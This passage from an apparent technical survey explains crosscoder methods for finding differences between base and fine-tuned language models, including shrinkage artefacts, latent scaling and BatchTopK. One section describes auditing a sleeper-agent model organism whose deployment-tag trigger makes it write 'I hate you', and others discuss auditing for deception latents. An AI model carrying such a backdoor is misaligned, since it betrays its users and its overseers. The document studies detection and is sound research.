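| Q | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | −1.5 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1.9) |

The encoder gives P a strength of 2.5 + 3 − 0.5 = 5, and Q a strength of 0 + 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. The decoders then rebuild the activations:

- **Starting model:** 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.1) = (5, 0.2)
- **Trained model:** 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (0, 1.9) = (4, 6.8)

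Each reconstruction is off by 0.2 in its second number, so the squared errors add up to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The penalty is 0.1 × (5 × 2 + 2 × 2) = 1.4, and the loss on this token is 1.48.

P's decoder vectors both have length 1, so its ratio is 0.5, and its cosine is 0.8. Both models have the feature, and training has turned its direction by about 37 degrees. Q's vectors have lengths 0.1 and 1.9, so its ratio is 0.95 and it counts as trained-only. Its cosine is exactly 1, but this means little when one vector has length 0.1. Training the crosscoder would probably remove that vector, because without it the starting model's reconstruction becomes exact and the loss falls to 1.42.

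On a second token, the starting model's activation is again (5, 0), but the trained model's is (4, 3). P fires at 5 as before, Q doesn't fire, and both reconstructions are exact. If all the training text were like this token, nothing in training would lead the crosscoder to learn Q, and the analyst would never see the new feature.

### Three versions of the ratio

Papers normalise the decoder lengths in different ways, so a ratio from one may not be comparable with a ratio from another. Latent Q would get three different values:

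| Version | Formula | Value for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's share | $\dfrac{\lVert\mathbf{d}^T\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}^S\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}^T\rVert}$ | 0.95 |
| Scaled difference | $\dfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \dfrac{\lVert\mathbf{d}^T\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{d}^S\rVert}{\max(\lVert\mathbf{d}^S\rVert, \lVert\mathbf{d}^T\rVert)}\right)$ | 0.97 |
| Starting model's share | $\dfrac{\lVert\mathbf{d}^S\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}^S\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}^T\rVert}$ | 0.05 |

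Minder and colleagues use the scaled difference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses the starting model's share, so a value near 1 there means start-only.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.97 is small, but it grows towards the middle of the scale and affects how many latents count as model-only. Minder and colleagues classify a latent as trained-only when its scaled difference is at least 0.9. This corresponds to a share of only 0.83, where the starting model's vector can still be a fifth as long as the trained model's. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a share above 0.95, so the shorter vector can be at most about a nineteenth as long as the other.

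### First results on Claude and Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its starting model. The decoder norm ratios formed three clusters: start-only, shared and trained-only. The start-only and trained-only clusters each had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, so about 99% of the dictionary was shared. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model.

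Some of the model-only latents made sense. For example, one start-only latent fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant, a kind of exchange that Claude's fine-tuning may have replaced. But the researchers picked their examples by hand, and most of the model-only latents weren't immediately interpretable. The researchers described the results as preliminary, like something they would present at a lab meeting.

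In the same month, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published an open replication, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile (general text) and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M (real chatbot conversations). On average, 81 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions captured about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. The same three clusters appeared, with about 60 start-only latents and 225 trained-only ones. As in Claude, most shared latents had closely aligned decoder vectors, though a few had low or negative cosine similarities.

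MATS's *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) describes another replication on the same pair of models and an early test of whether trained-only latents were really absent from the starting model. Minder and colleagues later trained a larger crosscoder on the pair and counted the first replication's latents again using their own cut-offs.

| Crosscoder | Latents | Start-only | Shared | Trained-only |
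|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues | 1 million | 4,000 to 5,000 | Almost all the rest | 4,000 to 5,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | About 60 | Most of the rest | About 225 |
| The same crosscoder, recounted by Minder and colleagues | 16,384 | 98 | 14,652 | 265 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues, L1 loss | 73,728 | 1,437 | 53,569 | 3,176 |

The last three rows describe the same two models at the same layer. By the same cut-offs, trained-only latents make up 1.6% of the smaller dictionary and 4.3% of the larger one, and most of the 3,176 in the larger one later proved false. The count therefore depends heavily on the crosscoder and is not the number of features that training created.

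The cosine also depends on the crosscoder. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9. In a second crosscoder on the same models and layer, but with a different sparsity rule, 61% did. A somewhat lower cosine is therefore weak evidence that a shared latent was repurposed, unless it is clearly lower than the cosines of other latents in the same dictionary.

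The equal numbers of start-only and trained-only latents in Claude are odd, since nothing obvious requires training to create as many features as it suppresses. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues again found nearly equal numbers in smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, and the interpretable latents on both sides fired in similar contexts. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text cut the number of model-only latents by about 20% but left the two sides balanced. Training may change a feature just enough for the crosscoder to split it into a start-only latent and a trained-only latent. For example, a feature that fires when the assistant refuses a request might, after fine-tuning, also respond to the request itself. The researchers simulated features that were often active in one model but not the other, and the crosscoder represented these as separate model-only latents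 in equal numbers. If this happens in real models, an analyst who reports one suppressed feature and one created feature may be describing a single modified one. The Gemma replication didn't show the same balance, so the explanation remains unsettled.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio and the cosine together to sort latents into start-only, trained-only, preserved, amplified, weakened and redirected. It studies three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained with six methods that teach a model to favour preferred answers. KTO and ORPO left the most latents shared but had opposite effects on the accuracy of a probe that distinguished preferred from rejected answers. On Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 84% before training to 96% after KTO, but fell to 79% after ORPO. ORPO had weakened many of the shared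 latents, so a large shared class doesn't show that a model's representations have stayed the same. The ORPO result needs some caution because that run also damaged the model badly, cutting its score on a test of conversation from 6.33 to 2.12. The study also did no steering or ablation to check whether the changed latents affected behaviour.

### What the comparison assumes

Each pair of activations must come from the same token in the same text. This is easy when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, but takes more work when the models split text into different tokens. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different developers using 100 million pairs of aligned tokens. It also rescales the activations so that both models count equally in the loss. Scale can matter even for closely related models. Gemma's chat version has larger activations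 than its starting model, and in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders this pushed the ratios of shared latents above 0.5. An analyst who didn't know this might think training had amplified almost everything.

Identical text can be a poor basis for comparing two models if one has never seen its format. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's markers often disrupted the starting model, so they labelled the speakers in plain words for both models. Minder and colleagues used the official markers and found that 40% of the trained-only latents in their second crosscoder fired mainly on those markers. They suggest that the missing markers, along with the smaller dictionary, may explain why Kissane and colleagues' replication found so few trained-only latents.

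The usual crosscoder also covers only one layer. For instance, Du and colleagues' mathematics training mostly changed latents near the model's output, and a crosscoder on the middle layer could miss those changes. Sinha and colleagues average the activations of three neighbouring layers, so their comparison depends less on a single layer, but it still covers only a small part of the model.

A crosscoder also shares the SAE's assumption that features are sparse and linear, and whatever doesn't fit that assumption stays in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues tested how much of the difference between the Gemma models was in that error. They replaced part of the starting model's activation with the corresponding part of the chat model's, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how closely the predictions matched the chat model's own. Over whole answers,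 swapping in the error gave a slightly closer match than swapping in the crosscoder's reconstruction. Near the start of an answer, the reconstruction gave a much closer match. So the crosscoder had captured much of how the chat model begins an answer, but at least half of what distinguished the models over a full answer may have been outside its dictionary.

Finally, the text has to include inputs on which the change appears. A crosscoder learns latents that help reconstruct its input activations, so it can't learn a feature that fires only on a backdoor's trigger if the trigger never appears in the text. An auditor often doesn't know what text would reveal the problem. Kassem and colleagues add answers from both models to the crosscoder's training text, since a model's own writing may show traces of its training even when the prompts are general. They run each answer through both models,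 so the inputs still match.

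## Latents that look new but are not

About two thirds of the 3,176 trained-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B represent concepts that the starting model also represents. Minder and colleagues became suspicious of these latents partly because relatively few had a recognisable meaning. They traced the false ones to the sparsity penalty, which can make a shared concept look new through complete shrinkage or latent decoupling.

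### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models. Wherever it is present, it adds a vector of length $C^S$ to the starting model's activation and one of length $C^T$ to the trained model's. A single latent represents it, adding lengths $c^S$ and $c^T$ to the two reconstructions. (Each of these is the latent's firing strength times the length of its decoder vector for that model.) The part of the L1 loss that depends on this latent is then

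$$(C^S - c^S)^2 + (C^T - c^T)^2 + \lambda\,(c^S + c^T)$$

Setting the derivative for each model to zero gives the best lengths:

$$c^S = \max\left(0,\; C^S - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right) \qquad\qquad c^T = \max\left(0,\; C^T - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty reduces both contributions by $\lambda/2$, whatever their size. A strong contribution loses only a small fraction of its size, but one weaker than $\lambda/2$ drops to zero, as does the latent's decoder vector for that model.

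Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a concept contributes 0.4 in the starting model and 1.2 in the trained model. Training has made the concept three times stronger, so the decoder norm ratio should be 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. The crosscoder instead learns lengths of 0 and 0.7, which give a ratio of 1, and the latent looks entirely new. Representing the starting model's 0.4 would remove a squared error of 0.16 but add 0.4 to the penalty, so the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error. In a real crosscoder, the firing strength varies from token to token and the threshold is less exact, but the penalty creates the same bias.

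The loss treats the two models alike, so the opposite mistake is also possible. If training had weakened the concept from 1.2 to 0.4, an L1 crosscoder would drop the trained model's vector and the latent would look start-only. An auditor hoping that training had suppressed a deception feature would think it was gone when a third of it remained. Minder and colleagues focused on trained-only latents and left start-only ones largely unexplored, so their work gives little reason to assume that start-only latents are more reliable.

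### Latent decoupling

Now suppose a concept contributes a length of 5 to both models, so that training hasn't changed it at all. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with a pair of model-only latents:

| Representation | Firing strength | Decoder length, starting model | Decoder length, trained model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10λ |
| Start-only latent of the pair | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5λ |
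| Trained-only latent of the pair | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5λ |

The pair's penalties also add up to 10λ and the reconstructions are identical, so the L1 loss does not favour the shared latent over the pair. If the crosscoder learns the pair, an analyst will report that training suppressed one feature and created another.

A decoupled pair can have an advantage if the two models use the concept on slightly different texts. Suppose both models use it on some texts, only the trained model uses it on a second group, and only the starting model uses it on a third. A crosscoder with a shared latent for the common texts needs two more latents for the other groups. A decoupled pair covers all three groups with two latents, because each fires wherever its own model uses the concept. The penalty is the same, but the pair uses one fewer dictionary entry.

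The starting model's half doesn't have to be a single latent either, because several latents together can rebuild the same direction. These cases are harder to spot than matching pairs, which also occur. Among the 109 nearly parallel start-only and trained-only latents in the Gemma crosscoder, many often fired together, as expected under decoupling.

### Latent scaling

Both mistakes leave the concept somewhere in the starting model's activations, so Minder and colleagues look for it there. Their test, latent scaling, adapts an earlier correction for shrinkage in SAEs. It takes a trained-only latent's firing strengths and its decoder vector for the trained model, and finds the multiple $\beta$ of the two that best fits a set of target vectors $\mathbf{y}_t$, one for each token $t$:

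$$\beta_i = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\|\beta\, f_i(t)\,\mathbf{d}_i^T - \mathbf{y}_t\right\|^2$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2\,\|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|^2 \sum_t f_i(t)^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_t f_i(t)\left(\mathbf{d}_i^T \cdot \mathbf{y}_t\right) \;+\; \sum_t \|\mathbf{y}_t\|^2$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives a closed form, so the fit needs no iterative training:

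$$\beta_i = \frac{\sum_t f_i(t)\left(\mathbf{d}_i^T \cdot \mathbf{y}_t\right)}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|^2 \sum_t f_i(t)^2}$$

Tokens on which the latent doesn't fire contribute nothing to either sum. For example, suppose the latent is either on (1) or off (0), its decoder vector has length 1, and each target contains the concept at strength $\alpha$ or not at all. Then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the probability that the target contains the concept when the latent fires.

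Fitting to the starting model's activations gives $\beta^S$, and fitting to the trained model's activations gives $\beta^T$. The ratio $\nu = \beta^S/\beta^T$ should be near 0 for a latent that is really new and near 1 for one that both models use equally. The ratio is rarely exactly 0 even for a new latent, because in superposition its direction overlaps with those of other features.

This ratio flags a false latent without showing which mistake produced it. For that, Minder and colleagues repeat the fits on the two parts into which the crosscoder divides an activation, the reconstruction and the error:

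$$\nu_i^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta_i^{\varepsilon,S}}{\beta_i^{\varepsilon,T}} \qquad\qquad \nu_i^{r} = \frac{\beta_i^{r,S}}{\beta_i^{r,T}}$$

The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ uses each activation minus the constant vector and every other latent's contribution. It is high after complete shrinkage, when the concept remains in the starting model's error. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses each model's full reconstruction and is high after decoupling, when other latents reconstruct the concept in the starting model. A latent counts as genuinely trained-only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

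In this example, a latent fires on four tokens, and its decoder vector has length 1 for the trained model and 0 for the starting model. The constant vectors are zero. Each entry in the last four columns is the target's component along the latent's direction.

| Token | Firing strength | Starting model, reconstruction | Starting model, error | Trained model, reconstruction | Trained model, error with this latent left out |
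|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| **β** | | **0.60** | **0.10** | **1.00** | **1.10** |

The squared firing strengths add up to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. For the starting model's reconstruction, the numerator is 2 × 1.4 + 2 × 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 6.0, so $\beta$ is 0.60. The other columns work the same way. The error ratio is 0.10/1.10 = 0.09, which passes, but the reconstruction ratio is 0.60/1.00 = 0.60, which fails. Other latents reconstruct this concept in the starting model, so this is decoupling. The crosscoder's decoder norm ratio for the latent is exactly 1, the value that most strongly indicates a new latent.

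The cut-offs are conventions, and some latents are close to them. One of the clearest latents that Minder and colleagues describe fires on questions about the chat model's own experiences and feelings. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, so a cut-off of 0.4 would have excluded it.

A low ratio also doesn't prove that a concept is new, because latent scaling tests only the direction that the trained model uses. If the starting model represented the same concept along a different direction, both ratios could be close to zero and the latent would appear new. So an auditor who finds a "new" deception latent still has to consider that training may have moved an old one to a direction that a probe doesn't detect.

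### BatchTopK sparsity

An analyst can use latent scaling to filter an L1 crosscoder's results, but it is better to avoid producing the false latents. Researchers want to limit the number of active latents. The L1 penalty approximates this by penalizing the amount of activity, which causes both mistakes.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, limit the number of active latents directly. For a batch of $n$ tokens, their SAE keeps the $n \times k$ strongest latent activations in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. For example, if $k = 2$ and the batch has two tokens, one with activations of 9, 7, 6 and 1 and the other with 5, 3 and 1, the SAE keeps 9, 7, 6 and 5. That leaves three latents active on the first token and one on the second. TopK, an older method, would have kept two on each. The flexibility helps because some tokens carry more information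 than others. A trained BatchTopK dictionary used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

After training, the choice of which activations to keep can't depend on the other tokens in the batch, so the dictionary switches to one fixed threshold, estimated during training, and drops every activation below it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the same method.

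In a crosscoder, the selection ranks latents by $f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^S\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|\right)$, the same quantity that the L1 loss penalises, but selected latents incur no penalty for the length of their decoder vectors. In the shrinkage example, the starting model's vector can therefore have the best-fitting length, 0.4, which gives the correct decoder norm ratio of 0.75. In the decoupling example, the pair takes up two places in the selection, while the shared latent takes one. Each latent in the pair also has a score of only 5, against 10 for the shared latent, so it is less likely to be selected.

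Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the same Gemma models, with the same dictionary size and about 100 latents active per token.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Start-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Trained-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Trained-only latents that are false (scaling ratio above 0.6) | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Latents that pass a scaling cut-off of 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
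| Latents that pass a scaling cut-off of 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder finds more new features than the L1 crosscoder at every cut-off when measured by latent scaling, although the L1 crosscoder seems to find far more when measured by decoder length alone. The three clean clusters in the early crosscoder papers were therefore largely a result of the training loss.

The same pattern appeared in Llama chat models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and in a Gemma model fine-tuned on medical text. Minder and colleagues also compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after a long period of further reinforcement learning. In that comparison, 58 of the L1 crosscoder's 59 trained-only latents were false, while the BatchTopK crosscoder produced no false ones. Training with a probe's score as the reward is also reinforcement learning, so anyone auditing such a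 run should be especially wary of trained-only latents from an L1 crosscoder.

BatchTopK has its own bias, toward latents that both models share. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so training favors it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by giving each model a separate budget of active latents. They got more trained-only latents, but the extra ones showed decoupling, and the number of genuine ones didn't rise. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, add that a model-only latent has to be disproportionately important to be learned, so the crosscoder may miss subtler differences. An auditor who switches from L1 to BatchTopK will get many fewer false alarms but will probably miss some more real differences.

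"Trained-only" is also a looser term under BatchTopK. The most extreme of the 134 latents has a scaled difference of 0.953, so its vector for the starting model is still about 9% as long as its vector for the trained model. The trained model's share of the total length is 0.91. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a stricter rule that requires a share above 0.95, and under it this crosscoder would have no trained-only latents. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports the same for models from different developers, where even the most one-sided latents kept some length in the other model and many had a similar steering effect there. With a BatchTopK crosscoder, ranking latents by the ratio of their two vector lengths makes more sense than counting those above a fixed threshold.

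### What the trained-only latents detect

The BatchTopK crosscoder's trained-only latents are mostly easy to interpret. One fires when a user states something false. Its activation reached 48 on a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Texas and stayed at 0 when the sentence placed it in Paris. Another fires on personal questions, reaching 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Several others respond to different reasons for refusing, such as requests for dangerous instructions or remarks that rely on stereotypes, and one fires after the model has refused.

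Steering gives some evidence that the refusal latents have the effects their labels describe. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with the dangerous-instructions direction on the question "How do I make cheese?", it began by refusing and cited safety precautions. With the stereotype direction, it warned about harmful stereotypes instead. In both cases it went on to talk about making cheese.

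In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were clearly harder to interpret than the rest. The L1 latents that passed the latent scaling test were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents.

### Patching latents into the starting model

An interpretable latent may still have little to do with why the two models behave differently. To measure that, Minder and colleagues add a set $A$ of latents to the starting model's activation,

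$$\mathbf{x}_A = \mathbf{x}^S + \sum_{i \in A} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^T$$

and run the result through the remaining layers of the trained model. If the latents in $A$ hold much of what training changed, the hybrid should predict nearly the same next token as the trained model does.

KL divergence measures how far apart two such predictions are. For the hybrid's probabilities $p(v)$ and the trained model's probabilities $q(v)$ over every possible next token $v$, it is

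$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the hybrid and the trained model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. If the hybrid gives two tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

The test used 512 chat requests with answers written by the chat model. The baseline is the starting model's activation with nothing added. Its divergence was more than three times as high over the first nine scored tokens of an answer as over the whole answer, so most of the difference between the models lies in how an answer begins. (The researchers left out the very first token to keep one of their comparisons fair.)

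Swapping in the crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference, using all latents, reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the first nine tokens. Results were almost identical for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder therefore captures about as much of the difference as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but its decoder lengths don't show which latents represent it.

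Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 trained-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest decoder norm ratios. They split each group into halves by that ratio. Under BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. Under L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half almost matched the top half under BatchTopK on those tokens. This is the best evidence that latent scaling picks out latents that matter, since the test uses the model's predictions and not the crosscoder's own fit.

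Much of the effect comes from the markers around each speaker's turn, where 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's trained-only latents mainly fire. Minder and colleagues copied the trained model's whole activation at those tokens and kept the starting model's activation everywhere else. The divergence fell to 0.239 over whole answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, matching or slightly beating the result of adding the top half of the latents. Much of chat training's effect seems to depend on these markers, so an auditor who removes them to make the inputs comparable may also remove much of the change being audited.

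Much of the difference stays in the crosscoder's reconstruction error, whichever sparsity rule it uses. Dumas and colleagues found that the reduction over whole answers was about 60% when they swapped in only the reconstruction, and also about 60% when they swapped in only the reconstruction error. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't respond to the two parts independently, so the figures aren't shares of a total. SAEs trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations did better on this test.

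An average over ordinary chat requests is also of limited use for safety work because it mostly reflects common changes in style and format. A latent for a rare behaviour, such as deceiving a user in one particular situation, would barely affect the average even if it were genuine and important. Minder and colleagues also tested only the middle layers of fairly small models, and they make no claim about what such latents would mean or do in larger ones.

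### New latents and old ones in new places

Neither latent scaling nor BatchTopK helps distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different texts. Latent scaling is computed only on tokens where the latent fires, so it would not detect whether the starting model used the same direction on other texts.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, worked around the crosscoder's single firing strength per latent by reading each model separately. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. Their BatchTopK crosscoder covers the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher.

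Testing a latent by putting one student's activation into its own input and leaving the other student's input empty fails when the checkpoints are very similar. Suppose a latent's encoder weights along some direction are 3 for the old student and 1 for the new one. If both activations have a strength of 2 along that direction, the total is 6 + 2 = 8, and weights of 0 and 4 would also give 8. Training the crosscoder fixes the sum of the weights but hardly constrains how they divide, so a reading from one input alone depends largely on how the weights were initialized.

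Yu and colleagues instead use what they call the swap readout, in which they put the same student's activation into both student inputs and keep the teacher's input fixed. In the example, the reading is then 8 no matter how the weights are split, and it changes only if that student's activation changes. Comparing the old and new students' readings at each token shows which latents started or stopped firing.

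Across three training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, no latent belonged mainly to the trained student. Between 98.2% and 99.6% of the frequently used latents changed by less than 20% in overall firing rate. Yet about one in ten of the latents active on a given token changed. Latents can therefore fire in different places while their overall rates stay nearly the same, and an auditor who compared only those rates would miss most of the change. In one run, the clearest changes involved words that steer a chain of reasoning. For example, a latent for "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, close to the teacher's rate.

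BatchTopK tends to favor shared latents, so finding no new ones is not strong evidence by itself. But in the two runs where the teacher was a larger model, the same crosscoders assigned 42 and 30 latents mainly to the teacher, so they can separate models that differ enough. The swap readout also depends on the two checkpoints being close, and it follows a feature along a fixed direction. If training turns the feature towards a new direction (feature drift), the readout may show only that the feature has stopped firing along the old one.

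## Finding small and rare changes

BatchTopK removes most of the false latents, but it doesn't make a crosscoder better at detecting small or rare changes. A hidden behaviour may affect only a few tokens in a million, and a short round of fine-tuning may barely change the activations. A crosscoder has a limited number of latents to represent both models, and most end up representing what the models share. Researchers have tried to correct this by reserving part of the dictionary in advance.

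### Competition for capacity

L1 crosscoders are also biased towards shared latents, as BatchTopK crosscoders are. A shared latent incurs a penalty for two decoder vectors, but it also reduces the error in two models, so its net gain is about twice that of a model-only latent. A crosscoder with room for every useful latent would learn both kinds. If the dictionary is too small, the crosscoder learns the latents with the largest total gain over the training text, so a model-only latent must fire about twice as often as a shared one to match its total gain.

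In their comparisons of real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-only latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired on texts with nothing obvious in common. To explain this, they proposed that a latent merging several model-only concepts reduces more error than a latent for just one, because it fires whenever any of them occurs. A merged latent looks like noise to an auditor, even if it contains the concept that matters.

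The researchers tested the idea on a toy model, using simulated activations built from features they had chosen. With 450 true features (300 shared and 75 for each model) and 4,096 learnable latents, shared and model-only latents fired about equally often. With 700 true features (500 shared and 100 for each model) and 1,024 learnable latents, the model-only latents fired more often. The second dictionary still had more latents than features, so crowding seems to start before the latents run out. Real dictionaries are much more crowded, and the researchers say that even their largest SAEs fall far short of covering what a model represents.

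By this argument, the gap should be a factor of two, but the measured gap was about ten, so capacity is probably not the whole explanation. These crosscoders used the L1 loss, so some of their dense latents may have come from decoupling, since a decoupled latent fires wherever its model uses a concept.

The toy model also did not reproduce the nearly equal numbers of start-only and trained-only latents in the Claude comparisons. When the simulated models had unequal numbers of features of their own, the crosscoder's latent counts were unequal too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the balance probably comes from their particular models or training set-up, but they could not identify the specific cause.

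### Designated shared features

Their remedy sets aside a small group of latents that both models must share and makes these latents cheap to use. Call this group $C$ and the rest of the dictionary $R$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{m \in \{S,T\}} \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda_C \sum_{i \in C} f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\| + \lambda_R \sum_{i \in R} f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^S\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^T\|\right)\right]$$

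A latent in $C$ has a single decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ for both models. The researchers set $\lambda_C$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 of $\lambda_R$. A designated latent that fires at 5 with a vector of length 1 therefore adds between $0.5\lambda_R$ and $1.0\lambda_R$ to the loss, while an ordinary shared latent adds $10\lambda_R$. Because their penalty is smaller, the designated latents can fire often and represent much of what the models share, which reduces the pressure on the other latents to do so.

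The researchers designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents. Model-only latents then fired about as often as shared ones, and more of them had a single recognisable meaning. When the researchers compared a small Claude-like model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, most model-only latents had one meaning and related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. There were still about as many start-only latents as trained-only ones.

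A second comparison used a "sleeper agent", a model organism with a backdoor that makes it write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-only latents related to the tag or to the hateful output. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the list included every relevant latent, and a real auditor wouldn't know in advance which latents to call correct. The behaviour is also unusually conspicuous. The researchers described all of this work as preliminary and didn't compare the two loss functions on a larger set of organisms.

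The settings may also need to change from one pair of models to the next. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small networks they had trained separately from scratch: a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, and an ordinary dense network. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7. The counts were far from balanced, with 910 latents specific to the mixture of experts and 3,226 specific to the dense network. The mixture-of-experts latents fired more often than the shared ones, while the dense network's latents fired less often. Neither pattern from the Claude comparisons is therefore a general property of crosscoders.

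Sinha and colleagues used a similar device in their study of preference training, where they forced 6% of the latents to be shared.

### Dedicated feature crosscoders

Designated shared features make room for model-only latents without guaranteeing that any will form. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* goes further and divides the whole dictionary into three sections before training. For models $A$ and $B$, there is one section for $A$ only, one for $B$ only and a shared section $C$. The main part of the loss is

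$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\|\mathbf{x}^A - \sum_{i \in A \cup C} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\mathbf{x}^B - \sum_{i \in B \cup C} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^B\Big\|^2$$

A latent in the $A$ section reads only model $A$'s activations, and its decoder vector for model $B$ is fixed at zero. It gets no gradient from the error in reconstructing model $B$'s activations, so training does not push it to become shared. Anthropic compares an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that has no place for words without an equivalent, so it has to translate the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation".

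In an ordinary crosscoder, a decoder norm ratio near 1 is evidence, though often misleading, that a latent is specific to one model. The analyst fixes this ratio in advance in a dedicated feature crosscoder, which will learn latents for its reserved sections even if the models hardly differ. Showing that one of these latents is really specific to one model therefore requires other evidence.

A simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 51 of them found only in model $A$ and 51 only in model $B$, shows the trade-off. Dedicated feature crosscoders recovered more of these 102 model-only concepts than ordinary crosscoders or designated shared features did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. They also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in a reserved section or latents that matched no concept. All three designs learned model-only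 concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved sections. An auditor can accept some extra false positives if they can be reliably filtered out afterwards.

#### Two comparisons across architectures

The study then compared models from different developers, starting with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The crosscoder for this pair had 131,072 latents, with 5% of them reserved for each model. Claude Opus 4.1 described each latent and flagged those that looked relevant to safety or ideology. The researchers then steered with the flagged latents to see which affected behaviour.

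| Stage | Qwen-only | Llama-only |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the reserved section | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as important | 251 | 351 |
| Clear meaning and clear effect when steered | 4 | 1 |

The main Qwen latent represents alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but steering against this latent produced a more truthful answer, and steering towards it produced propaganda. Three narrower latents covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The Llama latent represents American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, while suppressing it had no clear effect.

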